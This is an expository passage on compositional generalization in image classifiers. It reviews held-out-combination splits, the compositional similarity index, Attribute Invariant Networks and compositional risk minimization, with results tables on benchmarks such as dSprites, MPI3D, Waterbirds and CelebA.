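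When an attribute has a natural order, such as size, difficulty depends on where the held-out combinations sit in the grid of attribute values. If they are scattered, a network can often handle them by interpolating between neighbouring combinations. If they form a block in one corner, most of them have few neighbours in the training data.

Holding out a random share of combinations can be a very easy test. In dSprites, a dataset of simple shapes, every image shows a different combination of shape, size, rotation and position, so a random split always tests unseen combinations. But most test images have a near-copy in training, such as the same heart one step to the left. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) therefore uses a random split only as its baseline for ordinary generalization.

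Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, take two attributes with n values each and train on data in which each value occurs with exactly k values of the other attribute. With n = 4 and k = 2, for example, training covers 8 of the 16 combinations. By varying k, they can change how many combinations training covers without making any value rarer than the others.

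Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) analyse a much sparser design in *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*. It starts from a single anchor combination and adds, for each attribute, one combination that differs from the anchor only in that attribute. With ten two-valued attributes, training would cover 11 of 1,024 combinations.

### Two early experiments

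Madan, Henry and colleagues (2020), in *When and how CNNs generalize to out-of-distribution category-viewpoint combinations*, tested whether a network that had seen one car model only from the front, and another only from the side, could recognize the first car from the side. They rendered 15,000 street scenes with five car models and sorted the viewpoints into five ranges of 18 degrees, for 25 combinations. They also used photographs of six kinds of toy vehicle from six directions, and handwritten digits in nine positions or nine sizes. The networks had to name both the object and the viewpoint.

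The researchers withheld one cell per row and column, then trained networks on varying numbers of the remaining cells. They kept the number of training images fixed (3,400 for the cars), so more combinations meant fewer images of each. As the number of combinations in training increased, accuracy rose on the withheld combinations and fell slightly on the seen ones.

They also compared one network that learned to identify both the object and the viewpoint with two separate networks, one for each task. The shared network did as well or slightly better on seen combinations, but the separate networks did far better on withheld ones. A pair of separate networks even beat a shared network with eight times as many neurons, so size doesn't explain the difference.

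Madan and colleagues attribute the separate networks' advantage on withheld combinations to specialized neurons, which respond to one car model from every viewpoint or to one viewpoint for every car model. Separate networks had more strongly specialized neurons, and specialization rose with accuracy on these combinations. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is only correlational.

The study by Schott and colleagues was broader. They trained more than 2,000 models, covering 17 approaches, on four datasets in which a few known attributes determine each image. Three of their splits put about 30% of the images in training and the rest in the test, but each withheld something different:

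- The *composition* split withheld a corner of the grid, so every value occurred in training but some combinations did not.
- The *interpolation* split withheld values at regular intervals, such as every medium size between small and large.
- The *extrapolation* split withheld all values above a threshold, such as the largest sizes.

The models estimated each attribute as a number and were scored by R² = 1 − (mean squared error / variance of the attribute), which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for a model that always guesses the average. Scores were considerably lower on the other three splits than on the random split. The drop was largest on MPI3D, a set of photographs of objects on a robot arm. The main exception was Shapes3D, a set of rendered objects in a coloured room, where models did fairly well on composition and interpolation. The researchers suggest this is because the floor,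 wall and object are always in about the same place, so a model can read each colour from a fixed spot.

When a test image had an attribute outside the training range, models usually predicted a value too close to the training average, so they underestimated the size of very large objects. But when only one attribute was outside the range, they still estimated the others about as well as on the random split, though less consistently.

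Later papers disagree about what the composition split withheld. Uselis and colleagues describe the study's training sets as random samples covering 70% of all combinations, which does not match the original description. Camposampiero, Barbiero and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization*, interpret the split as withholding only combinations in which every attribute has a high value. But Schott and colleagues write that at least two attributes of each test image form an unseen combination, which could describe a much larger set.

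### The similarity index

Camposampiero and colleagues propose a number, the compositional similarity index c, to make such differences explicit. For each test image, find the training combination that shares the most attribute values with it, and count the shared values. The index c is the lowest count that the split allows. With I attributes, it ranges from 0 to I:

- At c = 0, the hardest test images share no value with any training image. Every test image has at least one value that never occurs in training, so this level tests new values, not new combinations.
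- At c = 1, every value occurs in training, but no two values of the hardest test images occur together there.
- At higher levels below I, the hardest test images share c values with some training image.
- At c = I, training covers every combination, and the test measures ordinary generalization to new images.

A network that learns two attributes as a unit can still succeed at c = 2 but may fail at c = 1. For example, it might recognize "small cube" as a single pattern, without separate features for size and shape. At c = 2, it can still classify a small blue cube correctly if training included small cubes in other colours. At c = 1, training may include no small cubes at all, and the network then needs separate features for size and shape.

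The index can't distinguish tests with only two attributes, because c = 1 is the only level between new values and ordinary generalization. Removing waterbirds on land from Waterbirds gives a test at c = 1. The car experiments are also at c = 1, whether training covers most of the grid or very little of it. The index also ignores distance along an ordered attribute, so a size one step beyond those seen in training counts the same as one ten steps beyond. Camposampiero and colleagues recognize that the size, number and position of the withheld blocks also affect difficulty, but leave those factors for future study.

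### A split worked through on a small grid

The algorithm that creates these splits first sets a threshold for each attribute. Values at or above the threshold are the ones it will keep apart, and "marked" is a convenient name for them. For a chosen c, it then goes through these steps:

1. It lists every set of c + 1 attributes.
2. For each set, it removes from training all combinations that have marked values for every attribute in the set.
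3. It uses everything it removed as the test.

Suppose the attributes are shape (cube, sphere, cylinder), colour (red, green, blue) and size (small, medium, large), which gives 27 combinations. Let the last value of each attribute (cylinder, blue and large) be marked.

For c = 1, the algorithm goes through the three pairs of attributes. For shape and colour, it removes the blue cylinders in all three sizes. For shape and size, it removes the two remaining large cylinders. For colour and size, it removes the two remaining large blue objects. This gives seven combinations for testing and leaves 20 for training. Blue, large and cylinder each still occur in training, but no two of them occur together.

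| c | Attribute sets | Training combinations | Test combinations | Closest training match for a large blue cylinder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 single attributes | 8 | 19 | None of its values occurs |
| 1 | 3 pairs | 20 | 7 | Small blue cube (1 shared value) |
| 2 | 1 set of three | 26 | 1 | Large blue sphere (2 shared values) |

In general, training keeps the combinations with at most c marked values, but the index describes only the hardest test images. At c = 1, only one of the seven test combinations, the large blue cylinder, shares just one value with its closest match. The other six share two, so a network could do well on average and still fail on the large blue cylinders that define the level.

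### The cost of testing attribute pairs separately

An older way to test every pair of attributes is to withhold combinations of one pair at a time and train a separate model for each pair. Five attributes have 10 pairs, and ten attributes have 45 pairs and 120 sets of three. Researchers must repeat each run for every network design and random seed. The algorithm above withholds combinations for all the pairs at once, so each design and seed needs only one training run, however many attributes there are.

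To compare the approaches, Camposampiero and colleagues also tested pairs separately on five datasets, which required more than 3,600 models. Accuracy was 11.6 points lower on average in the combined test, which is unsurprising because that test withholds about 40% of the data instead of 10% and requires the model to predict more attributes. The main types of network ranked similarly under both approaches.

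Testing pairs of attributes separately shows which ones cause errors, which a single score for all attributes would hide. The pair of shape and size was consistently difficult, on several datasets and for most networks. On dSprites, nearly all networks were perfect on seen combinations of shape and size, but most classified none of the withheld combinations correctly, and the best single network reached 17.8% accuracy.

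### Results of more than 5,000 training runs

The whole study included more than 5,000 training runs. Besides dSprites, Shapes3D and MPI3D, it used I-RAVEN (simple shapes from visual puzzles), Cars3D (rendered cars) and CLEVR (rendered solids in different materials). The networks predicted three to six attributes, depending on the dataset.

A prediction counted as correct only if every attribute was right. Under this exact-match score, a network that is right 90% of the time on each attribute, with independent errors, would score 73% with three attributes and 53% with six.

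The researchers aimed to use about 60% of the images for training and 40% for testing at every level of c. In their main text, they write instead that they excluded 60% of the attribute pairs, but the thresholds in their appendix don't fit that. The table shows exact-match accuracy on the test combinations for a ResNet-50 trained from scratch. A dash means that the level doesn't exist or is ordinary generalization.

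| Dataset | Attributes | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 | c = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 3 | 0.0% | 28.1% | 41.5% | – | – | – |
| Cars3D | 3 | 0.0% | 39.2% | 51.5% | – | – | – |
| dSprites | 4 | 0.0% | 24.7% | 88.3% | 84.8% | – | – |
| CLEVR | 4 | 0.0% | 34.1% | 56.0% | 81.3% | – | – |
| Shapes3D | 5 | 0.0% | 86.6% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 100.0% | – |
| MPI3D | 6 | 0.0% | 45.5% | 51.5% | 94.9% | 56.5% | 95.1% |

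Accuracy was essentially zero at c = 0 for every network and dataset, and close to perfect for almost every network when training covered all combinations. In between, accuracy mostly rose with c. A claim that networks can or cannot recombine attributes therefore means little without the value of c used in the test.

MPI3D is a clear exception, because accuracy dropped sharply at c = 4 and recovered at c = 5. The other networks that trained successfully show the same dip. Camposampiero and colleagues attribute the differences between levels entirely to c because, they say, the amount and variety of training data stay fixed. But the thresholds in their appendix imply that training covered about 74% of the MPI3D combinations at c = 3, 59% at c = 4 and 71% at c = 5. If they used those thresholds, the dip may come from the smaller training set, and differences in training set size could also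 explain part of the rise with c on other datasets.

Accuracy also depended on the type of network. This table shows accuracy at c = 1 for four ordinary designs and for an "explicitly disentangled" model, which trains a separate network for each attribute, much as Madan and colleagues did.

| Network | dSprites | I-RAVEN | Cars3D | Shapes3D | MPI3D | CLEVR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 24.7% | 28.1% | 39.2% | 86.6% | 45.5% | 34.1% |
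| DenseNet-121 | 56.1% | 3.8% | 38.1% | 79.9% | 54.9% | 25.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 35.2% | 42.4% | 30.1% | 88.5% | 39.3% | 23.0% |
| Swin-Base (transformer) | 37.7% | 20.0% | 33.3% | 83.4% | 37.0% | 11.1% |
| Separate networks | 61.3% | 76.1% | 46.7% | 96.1% | 70.8% | 54.0% |

None of the four ordinary designs was best on every dataset. DenseNet-121 beat the other three on dSprites and MPI3D but almost completely failed on I-RAVEN. The separate networks were the most accurate on all six datasets, which supports the earlier finding on cars. Fine-tuning networks pretrained on ImageNet generally gave worse results than training from scratch. In a side experiment, a ResNet-101 trained for up to 240 times as many steps still failed to generalize, and often got worse.

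Some of the published averages include runs that failed to train. On I-RAVEN at c = 2, for example, ConvNeXt-Base had a training accuracy of zero, so its test accuracy of zero isn't evidence of how well it handles unseen combinations.

### Attribute Invariant Networks

Separate networks generalize well but are expensive, since each attribute needs its own full set of parameters. Camposampiero and colleagues designed Attribute Invariant Networks to get most of the benefit with far fewer parameters. The prediction for attribute i has three stages:

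prediction for attribute i = gᵢ(m(hᵢ(image)))

Here hᵢ is a small encoder for attribute i, m is a large network that all attributes share, and gᵢ is a small output layer for attribute i. In the experiments, hᵢ was the first layer of a ResNet-18. Each encoder's output passes through m separately, so the features for different attributes never mix.

This structure determines which errors train each encoder. If the network gets an object's colour wrong, the correction changes the colour encoder and the shared part, but not the shape encoder. In an ordinary network, every layer before the output is shared by all the attributes.

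At c = 1, the new networks were 23.43 percentage points more accurate on average than an ordinary ResNet-18. They had 6.4% to 16% more parameters than the ResNet-18, while separate networks needed 300% to 600% more. Sharing reduces only the number of parameters, because the shared part still has to run once per attribute.

The choice of baseline makes the gain look larger than it might otherwise. ResNet-18 was one of the weaker networks on some datasets, as a comparison with the best ordinary network on each of four datasets shows:

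| Dataset | ResNet-18 | Best ordinary network | Attribute Invariant Network | Separate networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-RAVEN | 11.3% | 44.9% | 66.2% | 76.1% |
| Cars3D | 33.9% | 40.4% | 43.9% | 46.7% |
| MPI3D | 41.6% | 57.9% | 54.0% | 70.8% |
| CLEVR | 24.7% | 39.4% | 54.3% | 54.0% |

The new design still scored higher on three of the four, but by 4 to 21 points, and it scored lower than a DenseNet on MPI3D. A version based on DenseNet might do even better, but the researchers built theirs only on ResNet-18.

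The method also guarantees less than its name suggests. A prediction of shape is invariant to colour if it stays the same when the colour changes. The researchers prove the weaker result that errors on colour never alter the shape encoder. If every cylinder in training is red, the shape encoder can still learn to use red as a sign of a cylinder, because this reduces errors on shape. The researchers acknowledge that neither their design nor separate networks ensure full independence between attributes.

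### Whether BREEDS tests compositional generalization

Going by its labels, BREEDS does not test compositional generalization, because an unseen subclass is a new attribute value rather than a new combination of familiar ones. Of the levels above, it seems closest to c = 0, where every network scored essentially zero. But ResNet-50 correctly classified 58% of the unseen-subclass images in Living-17, far more than it would have by guessing.

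Much of the contrast comes from whether the correct label appeared in training. At c = 0, an exact match requires the network to output an attribute value, such as a colour, for which it never had a labelled example. Training teaches it to give that output a low score. In BREEDS, the correct answer for a papillon is "dog", a label that appeared thousands of times in training.

Madan and colleagues ran a test closer to BREEDS in this respect. They showed their networks four new car models and asked them to identify only the viewpoint, so the object was new but the correct answer was familiar. Accuracy again improved with more combinations in training. This is consistent with the finding by Schott and colleagues that one unfamiliar attribute hardly affects estimates of the others. A score of zero at c = 0 therefore doesn't mean that a network learns nothing useful about images with new values.

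Shared visual features could explain the rest. If a network has separate features for properties such as a long coat, a papillon may be a new combination of familiar features, like the spotted Dalmatian in the first section. BREEDS would then test compositional generalization after all. This interpretation has not been established, and the networks could equally be relying on a papillon's overall resemblance to one of the training breeds rather than recombining features.

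The existing experiments fit both accounts. Retraining only the last layer recovered most of the accuracy lost on unseen subclasses, so the features carry over to new breeds. Su and colleagues found that training on more subclasses per superclass helps, but this gives the model both more parts to recombine and more animals that an unseen one might resemble. Researchers could test the two accounts separately by labeling properties such as coat, ears and body shape. They could then compare unseen subclasses that are equally similar overall to the training subclasses but differ in whether all their parts are familiar.

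### Limits of fully labelled synthetic data

The index and the split algorithm both need a label for every attribute that defines the grid. A program that renders images can supply these, but a photograph of a dog in a park has no agreed list of attributes. Attribute Invariant Networks also need these labels because each encoder learns from the labels for one attribute. They can't separate unlabelled features, so they can't be used on the possible parts of a papillon.

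Synthetic datasets also make every combination possible and equally common. In real photographs, some combinations are rare and others can't occur. Uselis and colleagues add that a list of attribute values leaves out how objects relate to each other and which attribute belongs to which object. For example, "person, cat" describes both a cat on a person and a person on a cat. Madan and colleagues note that the objects they used are rigid, whereas an animal can look very different from the same viewpoint depending on its pose.

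It is unclear how much harder realistic images are. Schott and colleagues found that generalization got much worse as the images became more realistic. But in the later study, ResNet-50 did better at c = 1 on the photographs in MPI3D (45.5%) than on the simple drawings in I-RAVEN (28.1%). The later results on MPI3D are also much better than the earlier ones, and Camposampiero and colleagues say the cause is hard to identify because so much else changed between the two studies.

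To make one test less tidy, they removed the labels for colour and horizontal position from MPI3D and corrupted two labels in 10% of the training images. Accuracy for ResNet-50 was still zero at c = 0 and rose from 38.1% at c = 1 to 75.2% at c = 3. The separate networks, however, did slightly better at c = 1 (71.1%) than at c = 2 (67.6%), so even here accuracy did not always rise with c. The images were the same laboratory photographs of one object on a robot arm. Most of the natural-image datasets in the leave-one-out experiments have labels for only two attributes, so new combinations can be tested only at c = 1.

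## How an additive model extrapolates to unseen combinations

If the training data has no waterbirds on land, any guarantee about them requires an assumption that connects them to the groups it does have. Compositional risk minimization (CRM), which Mahajan and colleagues introduced in 2025, assumes that each attribute contributes separately to the probability of an image. Under this assumption, the other three groups determine the distribution of images in the missing group.

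### One term per attribute

Write p(x | y, a) for the probability density of an image x, given its bird type y and background a. CRM assumes that the logarithm of this density has the form:

log p(x | y, a) = f(x, y) + g(x, a) − log Z(y, a)

The term f(x, y) is high if the image fits the bird type, and g(x, a) is high if it fits the background. The normalizing constant Z(y, a) makes the density integrate to one and depends on the group but not on the image. Each additional attribute adds its own term. Mahajan and colleagues work with the negatives of these terms, called energies, and call any p of this form an additive energy distribution.

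Adding the logarithms of probabilities multiplies the probabilities, so the additive form suits images that must meet several conditions at once, such as showing a waterbird and having a land background. Each term can be any function of the whole image. The additive assumption rules out only a term that depends on the image, the bird type and the background together.

### The absent group as a signed sum

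Give each group a code of four digits, which record whether it has a waterbird, a landbird, a water background and a land background. The code for the absent group is then a sum of the other three codes, one of them with a minus sign:

waterbird on land = landbird on land − landbird on water + waterbird on water

(1, 0, 0, 1) = (0, 1, 0, 1) − (0, 1, 1, 0) + (1, 0, 1, 0)

Subtracting "landbird on water" from "landbird on land" leaves the change from water to land. Adding that change to "waterbird on water" gives "waterbird on land". Because the log-densities have one term per attribute, they follow the same sum:

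log p(x | waterbird, land) = log p(x | landbird, land) − log p(x | landbird, water) + log p(x | waterbird, water) + constant

The constant is the same for every image.

The *discrete affine hull* of the training groups is the set of all combinations whose codes are weighted sums of training codes, where the weights add up to one and can be negative. In Waterbirds, the hull of any three groups contains the fourth.

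Reweighting adds the densities of the three training groups, so whatever the weights, the mixture still consists of images from those groups. The additive model instead takes a signed sum of log-densities, which multiplies and divides the densities, and the result can peak where no training group does.

### A worked example with Gaussians

Mahajan and colleagues illustrate this with points in a plane. Two attributes each take the value 1 or −1, and each group's points follow a Gaussian distribution centred on its attribute values, with variance 1 in each direction. Training includes the groups centred on (1, 1), (−1, 1) and (1, −1) in equal shares, but not the group centred on (−1, −1).

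Apart from a constant, the log-density of a group with centre (m₁, m₂) is −½(x₁ − m₁)² − ½(x₂ − m₂)², which has one term per attribute. The signed sum for the absent group adds the log-densities for (−1, 1) and (1, −1) and subtracts the one for (1, 1). In the first coordinate this gives:

−½(x₁ + 1)² − ½(x₁ − 1)² + ½(x₁ − 1)² = −½(x₁ + 1)²

The second coordinate works the same way, so the total is exactly the log-density of a Gaussian centred on (−1, −1). A few points show how the peak moves:

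| Point | Group (−1, 1) | Group (1, −1) | Group (1, 1) | Signed sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (−1, −1) | −2 | −2 | −4 | 0 |
| (−1, 1) | 0 | −4 | −2 | −2 |
| (1, 1) | −2 | −2 | 0 | −4 |

None of the three training groups is centred on (−1, −1), yet the signed sum is highest there.

An ideal classifier for the first attribute, trained on the three groups, would give the point (−1, −1) a 53% probability of having the value 1, but the absent group has the value −1. Adding the recovered density and treating all four groups as equally likely raises the probability of −1 to 88%.

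### Why the extrapolation is exact

The general theorem concerns a model that has the additive form and is fitted to data that also have it. If the learned density equals the true density for every training group, it also equals the true density for every combination in the hull. The proof has four steps:

1. For each training group, the learned terms add up to the true terms plus a constant. Otherwise the two densities could not be equal for every image.
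2. A combination in the hull is a weighted sum of training groups, so its terms are the same weighted sum of the training groups' terms. This holds for the learned terms and for the true ones.
3. The learned terms for that combination therefore equal the true terms plus a weighted sum of constants, which is itself a constant.
4. Every density must integrate to one. Normalizing removes the constant, and the two densities are equal.

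### From densities to a classifier

Fitting a density to photographs is hard, because Z is an integral over all possible images. CRM avoids it by training a classifier. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a group given the image is proportional to:

exp( f(x, y) + g(x, a) + log p(y, a) − B(y, a) )

Here p(y, a) is the group's share of the training data. B(y, a), the bias, stands for log Z and is now just one number per group, which training can learn. The whole method has five steps:

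1. Add a last layer to a pretrained network, with one output per attribute value. For Waterbirds, the outputs are landbird, waterbird, land and water.
2. Train the network to predict the group, meaning both the bird type and the background, by minimizing the average loss. A group's score is the sum of its two outputs and the logarithm of its share, minus its bias.
3. Go through the training images once more to calculate a new bias, B*, for every combination, including the absent one.
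4. At test time, use B* and replace the training shares with equal shares, which are 1/4 each for Waterbirds.
5. Turn the scores into probabilities and add them up over backgrounds to get the probability of each bird type.

An ordinary group classifier has a separate output for each group, so the output for an absent group learns nothing useful. In CRM, the outputs for "waterbird" and "land" are both trained on other groups. Mahajan and colleagues prove that CRM makes the best possible predictions for any test groups in the hull if the classifier's probabilities for the training groups are exactly right for every possible image and the shares used at test time are correct.

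#### The extrapolated bias

The bias for a group absent from training does not affect the loss, so it keeps its arbitrary starting value. The group's score would therefore be too high or too low by an unknown amount.

The correct bias is the logarithm of the group's normalizing constant. CRM estimates it by averaging over the training images:

B*(y, a) = log of the average of exp( f(x, y) + g(x, a) ) / D(x)

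D(x) is the sum of exp( f + g + log p − B ) over the training groups. If the classifier fits perfectly, D(x) is the training density of the image times a factor that cancels because it also appears in the numerator. Dividing by this density turns an average over training images into an integral over all images.

This is importance weighting again, applied to images instead of groups. It works only if images typical of the absent group have some density under the training groups, and the theory assumes that every image has nonzero density under every group. In the Gaussian example, a training point at (−1, −1) would get about ten times the weight of the average point. Few training photographs are likely to resemble those of the absent group, so the estimate could depend heavily on a handful of them.

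Mahajan and colleagues tested the effects of this bias and of the equal shares by changing one at a time. The table gives worst-group accuracy, averaged over tests, each with a different group left out of training.

| Dataset | CRM | With the learned bias | With the actual test shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 78.7 | 55.7 | 75.2 |
| CelebA | 81.8 | 58.9 | 34.1 |
| MetaShift | 73.4 | 58.7 | 65.1 |
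| MultiNLI | 58.7 | 30.4 | 41.4 |
| CivilComments | 67.9 | 52.4 | 48.1 |
| NICO++ | 40.3 | 31.0 | 41.0 |

The learned bias lowered accuracy on every dataset, by 9 to 28 points. On Waterbirds, CRM with the learned bias did much worse than both logit-adjustment methods. The simplified code in the paper's appendix calculates B* but predicts with the learned bias, so anyone who copies it will run the weaker version.

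The last column shows that equal shares suit worst-group accuracy even when the test shares are known. When the researchers supplied the actual test shares, average accuracy on CelebA rose from 91.1% to 94.3%, but worst-group accuracy fell to 34.1%. The actual shares favour common groups, which suits average accuracy, while equal shares give a rare group as much weight as a common one.

### Which combinations the hull contains

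With two attributes, a grid shows which unseen combinations are in the hull. Link any two training cells that share a row or a column. Each set of linked cells forms a block, and the hull contains every cell where a row of the block crosses one of its columns. Suppose a dataset has four objects and four backgrounds, with six combinations in training:

| | Grass | Rock | Water | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
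| Dog | Training | Training | Outside | Outside |
| Cat | In the hull | Training | Outside | Outside |
| Car | Outside | Outside | Training | Training |
| Truck | Outside | Outside | In the hull | Training |

The hull contains cats on grass and trucks on water. Training includes both dogs and snow, but the hull doesn't contain dogs on snow because no chain of shared rows and columns connects the animals to the vehicles.

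Mahajan and colleagues prove that the additive assumption guarantees nothing outside the hull. In this example, one can add any function of the image to the terms for "dog" and "cat" and subtract it from the terms for "grass" and "rock" without changing the model's fit, because the two changes cancel for every animal in the training data. For dogs on snow, only one of the changes applies, so the prediction can be arbitrarily wrong. One more training combination, such as dogs on snow, would link the two blocks and bring the whole grid into the hull.

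If each of two attributes has d values, 2d − 1 combinations are enough to cover the grid, for example one full row and one full column. With m attributes, the minimum is m(d − 1) + 1. The sparse design described earlier uses exactly this minimum, training on 11 of 1,024 combinations.

#### Random training combinations

Someone who picks combinations at random needs more of them. Mahajan and colleagues show that the hull covers the whole grid with probability greater than 1 − 1/c if the number of random draws is at least:

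2c(md + d log d)

Five attributes with ten values each give 100,000 combinations. With c = 10, a probability above 90% requires about 1,461 draws, or 1.5% of the grid. The number of draws required grows almost in proportion to the number of attributes, while the number of combinations grows exponentially.

The formula applies only if d is sufficiently large. A version in the appendix adds a term, 2cd, which raises the bound in the five-attribute example to about 1,661 draws. The bound is useless for small grids. With two attributes of ten values each, the longer formula gives about 1,061 draws, although there are only 100 combinations. The bound is also loose, because it comes from multiplying the average number of draws by c. In the five-attribute example, that average is at most about 166.

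In simulations with Gaussian data, CRM was trained on 20% of the combinations of two attributes and predicted one of the attributes with about 90% accuracy. With seven to nine binary attributes, training on 10% of the combinations kept accuracy within 10 points of that from training on all of them. The simulated data satisfy the additive assumption by construction. In the smallest two-attribute simulation, 20% is 20 of 100 combinations, and the hull of 20 randomly chosen combinations would rarely contain all 100. High average accuracy therefore doesn't show that CRM handled every combination.

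Gaps in real data are also unlikely to be random. A dataset might have animals only outdoors and furniture only indoors. Its combinations would then form two separate blocks, however many kinds of animal and furniture it included.

### Earlier additive theories

Earlier theories assumed that a function's output, rather than a log-density, is additive. Dong and Ma (2023), in *First Steps Toward Understanding the Extrapolation of Nonlinear Models to Unseen Domains*, studied models that sum an arbitrary function of each feature. They proved, under assumptions they call stylized, that such models can extrapolate to unseen distributions if the covariance of the features is well-conditioned, which roughly means that no feature is almost a linear function of the others. Mahajan and colleagues point out that, for features with a finite number of values, this condition means that the observed combinations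 form one connected block. The discrete affine hull extends this to data with several blocks.

In *Compositional Generalization from First Principles*, Wiedemer, Mayilvahanan and colleagues (2023) allow the parts to combine in ways other than addition, but the rule for combining them must be built into the model. In their main example, a program draws two simple shapes separately and lays one over the other. They trained networks to produce the image from the shapes' attributes, using only images in which one of the two shapes had its standard form. An ordinary network had an R² of 0.95 on the training combinations and −0.50 on all combinations, worse than always predicting the average. A network with the overlay step built in scored 0.95 on all combinations. The training images must also vary enough to show every part of the shape behind, since the one in front can hide it.

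Lachapelle, Mahajan and colleagues (2023) used no attribute labels in *Additive Decoders for Latent Variables Identification and Cartesian-Product Extrapolation*. Their model finds the variables that describe each object by learning to reconstruct images as a sum of one image per object. If training includes two balls at various heights but never both high at once, the model can still generate an image with both high. However, a plain sum can't represent one object hiding another.

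In all three theories, each combination of inputs has a single output, whereas an additive log-density allows many images for each combination. It also covers attributes that don't add up pixel by pixel, such as the shape, size and colour of one object.

### Accuracy with one group absent

Mahajan and colleagues compared CRM with seven other methods by removing one group at a time from training and validation. The table gives worst-group accuracy.

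| Dataset | CRM, all groups present | CRM, one group absent | Best other method, one group absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 86.0 | 78.7 | 77.3 (supervised logit adjustment) |
| CelebA | 89.0 | 81.8 | 67.8 (GroupDRO) |
| MetaShift | 74.7 | 73.4 | 68.2 (logit correction) |
| MultiNLI | 74.7 | 58.7 | 55.0 (supervised logit adjustment) |
| CivilComments | 70.0 | 67.9 | 65.7 (logit correction) |
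| NICO++ | 39.0 | 40.3 | 37.3 (risk extrapolation) |

CRM's lead is large only on CelebA and MetaShift. On Waterbirds, the difference of 1.4 points is about the size of the standard errors. On NICO++, the difference is 3.0 points, and both methods have a standard error of 4.3. NICO++ is also a weak test of groups absent from training, because only the validation data differ between the two columns.

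When all groups were present in training, other methods did better than CRM on three datasets. On MetaShift, for example, GroupDRO reached 80.7% and CRM 74.7%. CRM's advantage is therefore fairly specific to absent groups. Its average accuracy can also be somewhat lower. With one group absent from Waterbirds training data, CRM averaged 87.1% over all test images, compared with 89.3% for supervised logit adjustment.

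CRM's advantage is clearer in the results for each removed group. The next table compares CRM's lowest result on each dataset with the highest of the other methods' lowest results. It omits NICO++ because that dataset has only one version of the test.

| Dataset | Removed group that was hardest for CRM | CRM's lowest result | Highest such result for another method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Landbirds on water | 73.0 | 69.0 |
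| CelebA | Blond women | 73.3 | 51.7 |
| MetaShift | Indoor dogs | 70.0 | 62.0 |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs without a negation word | 31.0 | 20.0 |
| CivilComments | One class of comments mentioning Muslims | 60.0 | 55.0 |

Other methods beat CRM on some removed groups. Without indoor cats in MetaShift, ERM reached 80.3% and CRM 73.3%. Without neutral pairs that contain a negation word in MultiNLI, logit correction reached 75.3% and CRM 62.3%. But CRM avoided most of the severe failures. On CelebA, its results ranged from 73.3% to 88.0%, while those of logit correction ranged from 21.0% to 82.3%. When MultiNLI contradictions with no negation word were removed, GroupDRO scored 0.0% and CRM 63.5%. CRM still failed badly on neutral pairs, where it scored 31.0%.

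The largest gain came on the version of CelebA with extra labels for glasses, hats and earrings. With one of its 32 groups absent, CRM averaged 63.2% and the next best method, logit correction, averaged 34.3%. Part of this gain comes from how the researchers set up the comparison. CRM had a separate term for each attribute, while the other methods treated gender, glasses, hats and earrings as a single attribute with 16 values. Handling attributes separately is a real benefit of the additive form, but the comparison doesn't show how well the other methods would do if adapted to do the same. Even with all groups present, CRM was well ahead, with 73.7% against 52.0% for logit correction, though logit correction's standard error was 26 points.

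On the five datasets where the researchers removed one group at a time, the missing group always lay inside the hull of the remaining groups. These experiments therefore test additivity when training covers almost all combinations. Only the Gaussian simulations support the prediction that a model can extrapolate from a few combinations to a very large number.

### How far the assumptions hold for photographs

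The theorem requires the classifier's probabilities to be exactly right for every possible image, including images of waterbirds on land. It is therefore consistent with the earlier argument that no training loss on three groups can separate the shape rule from the shape-and-background rule. In the Gaussian example, training data can come close to meeting this requirement because the groups overlap and about 10% of the training points fall in the quadrant around (−1, −1).

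Photographs from different groups hardly overlap. The group "waterbird on water" practically never produces an image of a waterbird on land. A network could therefore give a low "waterbird" output on every image with a land background, and the model would still be additive, since each term can depend on the whole image. This would barely change the training loss, because it would only affect probabilities that are already close to zero.

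The additive form thus can't fully explain CRM's results on photographs, which also depend on what networks tend to learn. With CRM, though, using the background to identify the bird does little to lower the loss, because once the "land" output is high, "landbird on land" is the only plausible training group and the bird outputs hardly matter. Logit adjustment removes the benefit in a similar way, which may be why its results on Waterbirds are so close to CRM's.

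Additivity is hard to check. It requires that, for any image, changing the background label from water to land changes the log-density by the same amount for both bird types, apart from a constant. This is a strong restriction if the image could plausibly come from any group. But if a photograph clearly shows a duck, its density given "landbird" is almost zero with either background, and nobody can reliably estimate the ratio of two numbers that small. Almost any collection of clear photographs could therefore fit the additive form, even though the signed sum depends on those ratios.

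Waterbirds is also an unusually favourable case. Its birds are cut-outs, so the setting doesn't affect how a bird looks. In ordinary photographs, ducks float on water and stand on land. A model trained only on floating ducks would have to handle an unseen posture on land, as well as a new combination of labels.

*An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026) notes that adding energies multiplies distributions only if each energy is a log-density up to a constant. Energies fitted by regression or with a margin loss, which only requires the right answer to score better than the others by a set amount, don't meet this condition. CRM meets it in principle because it minimizes the negative log-likelihood. But the overconfidence that Su and colleagues measured, even on familiar subclasses, suggests that networks trained with this kind of loss can still produce inaccurate probabilities.

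CRM also needs a label for every attribute of every training example, which Mahajan and colleagues call a key limitation. They suggest first inferring the attributes with methods from research on rare groups, but do not test this.

CRM can't extrapolate to attribute values absent from training, such as a desert background or an unseen subclass. Every training code has a zero in the position for the new value, so no weighted sum of those codes can have a one there.

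### Later work

Another approach is to generate images of the absent combination and train on them. *Compositional World Knowledge leads to High Utility Synthetic data* (2025) considers CelebA without blond women. It reports that standard diffusion models violate conditional independence between attributes when their training data lack some combinations, and it traces this to their training objective. With a corrected objective, the models generated the missing combinations, and training classifiers on the resulting images worked better than established methods for subpopulation shift. This approach also depends on an assumption about how attributes combine.

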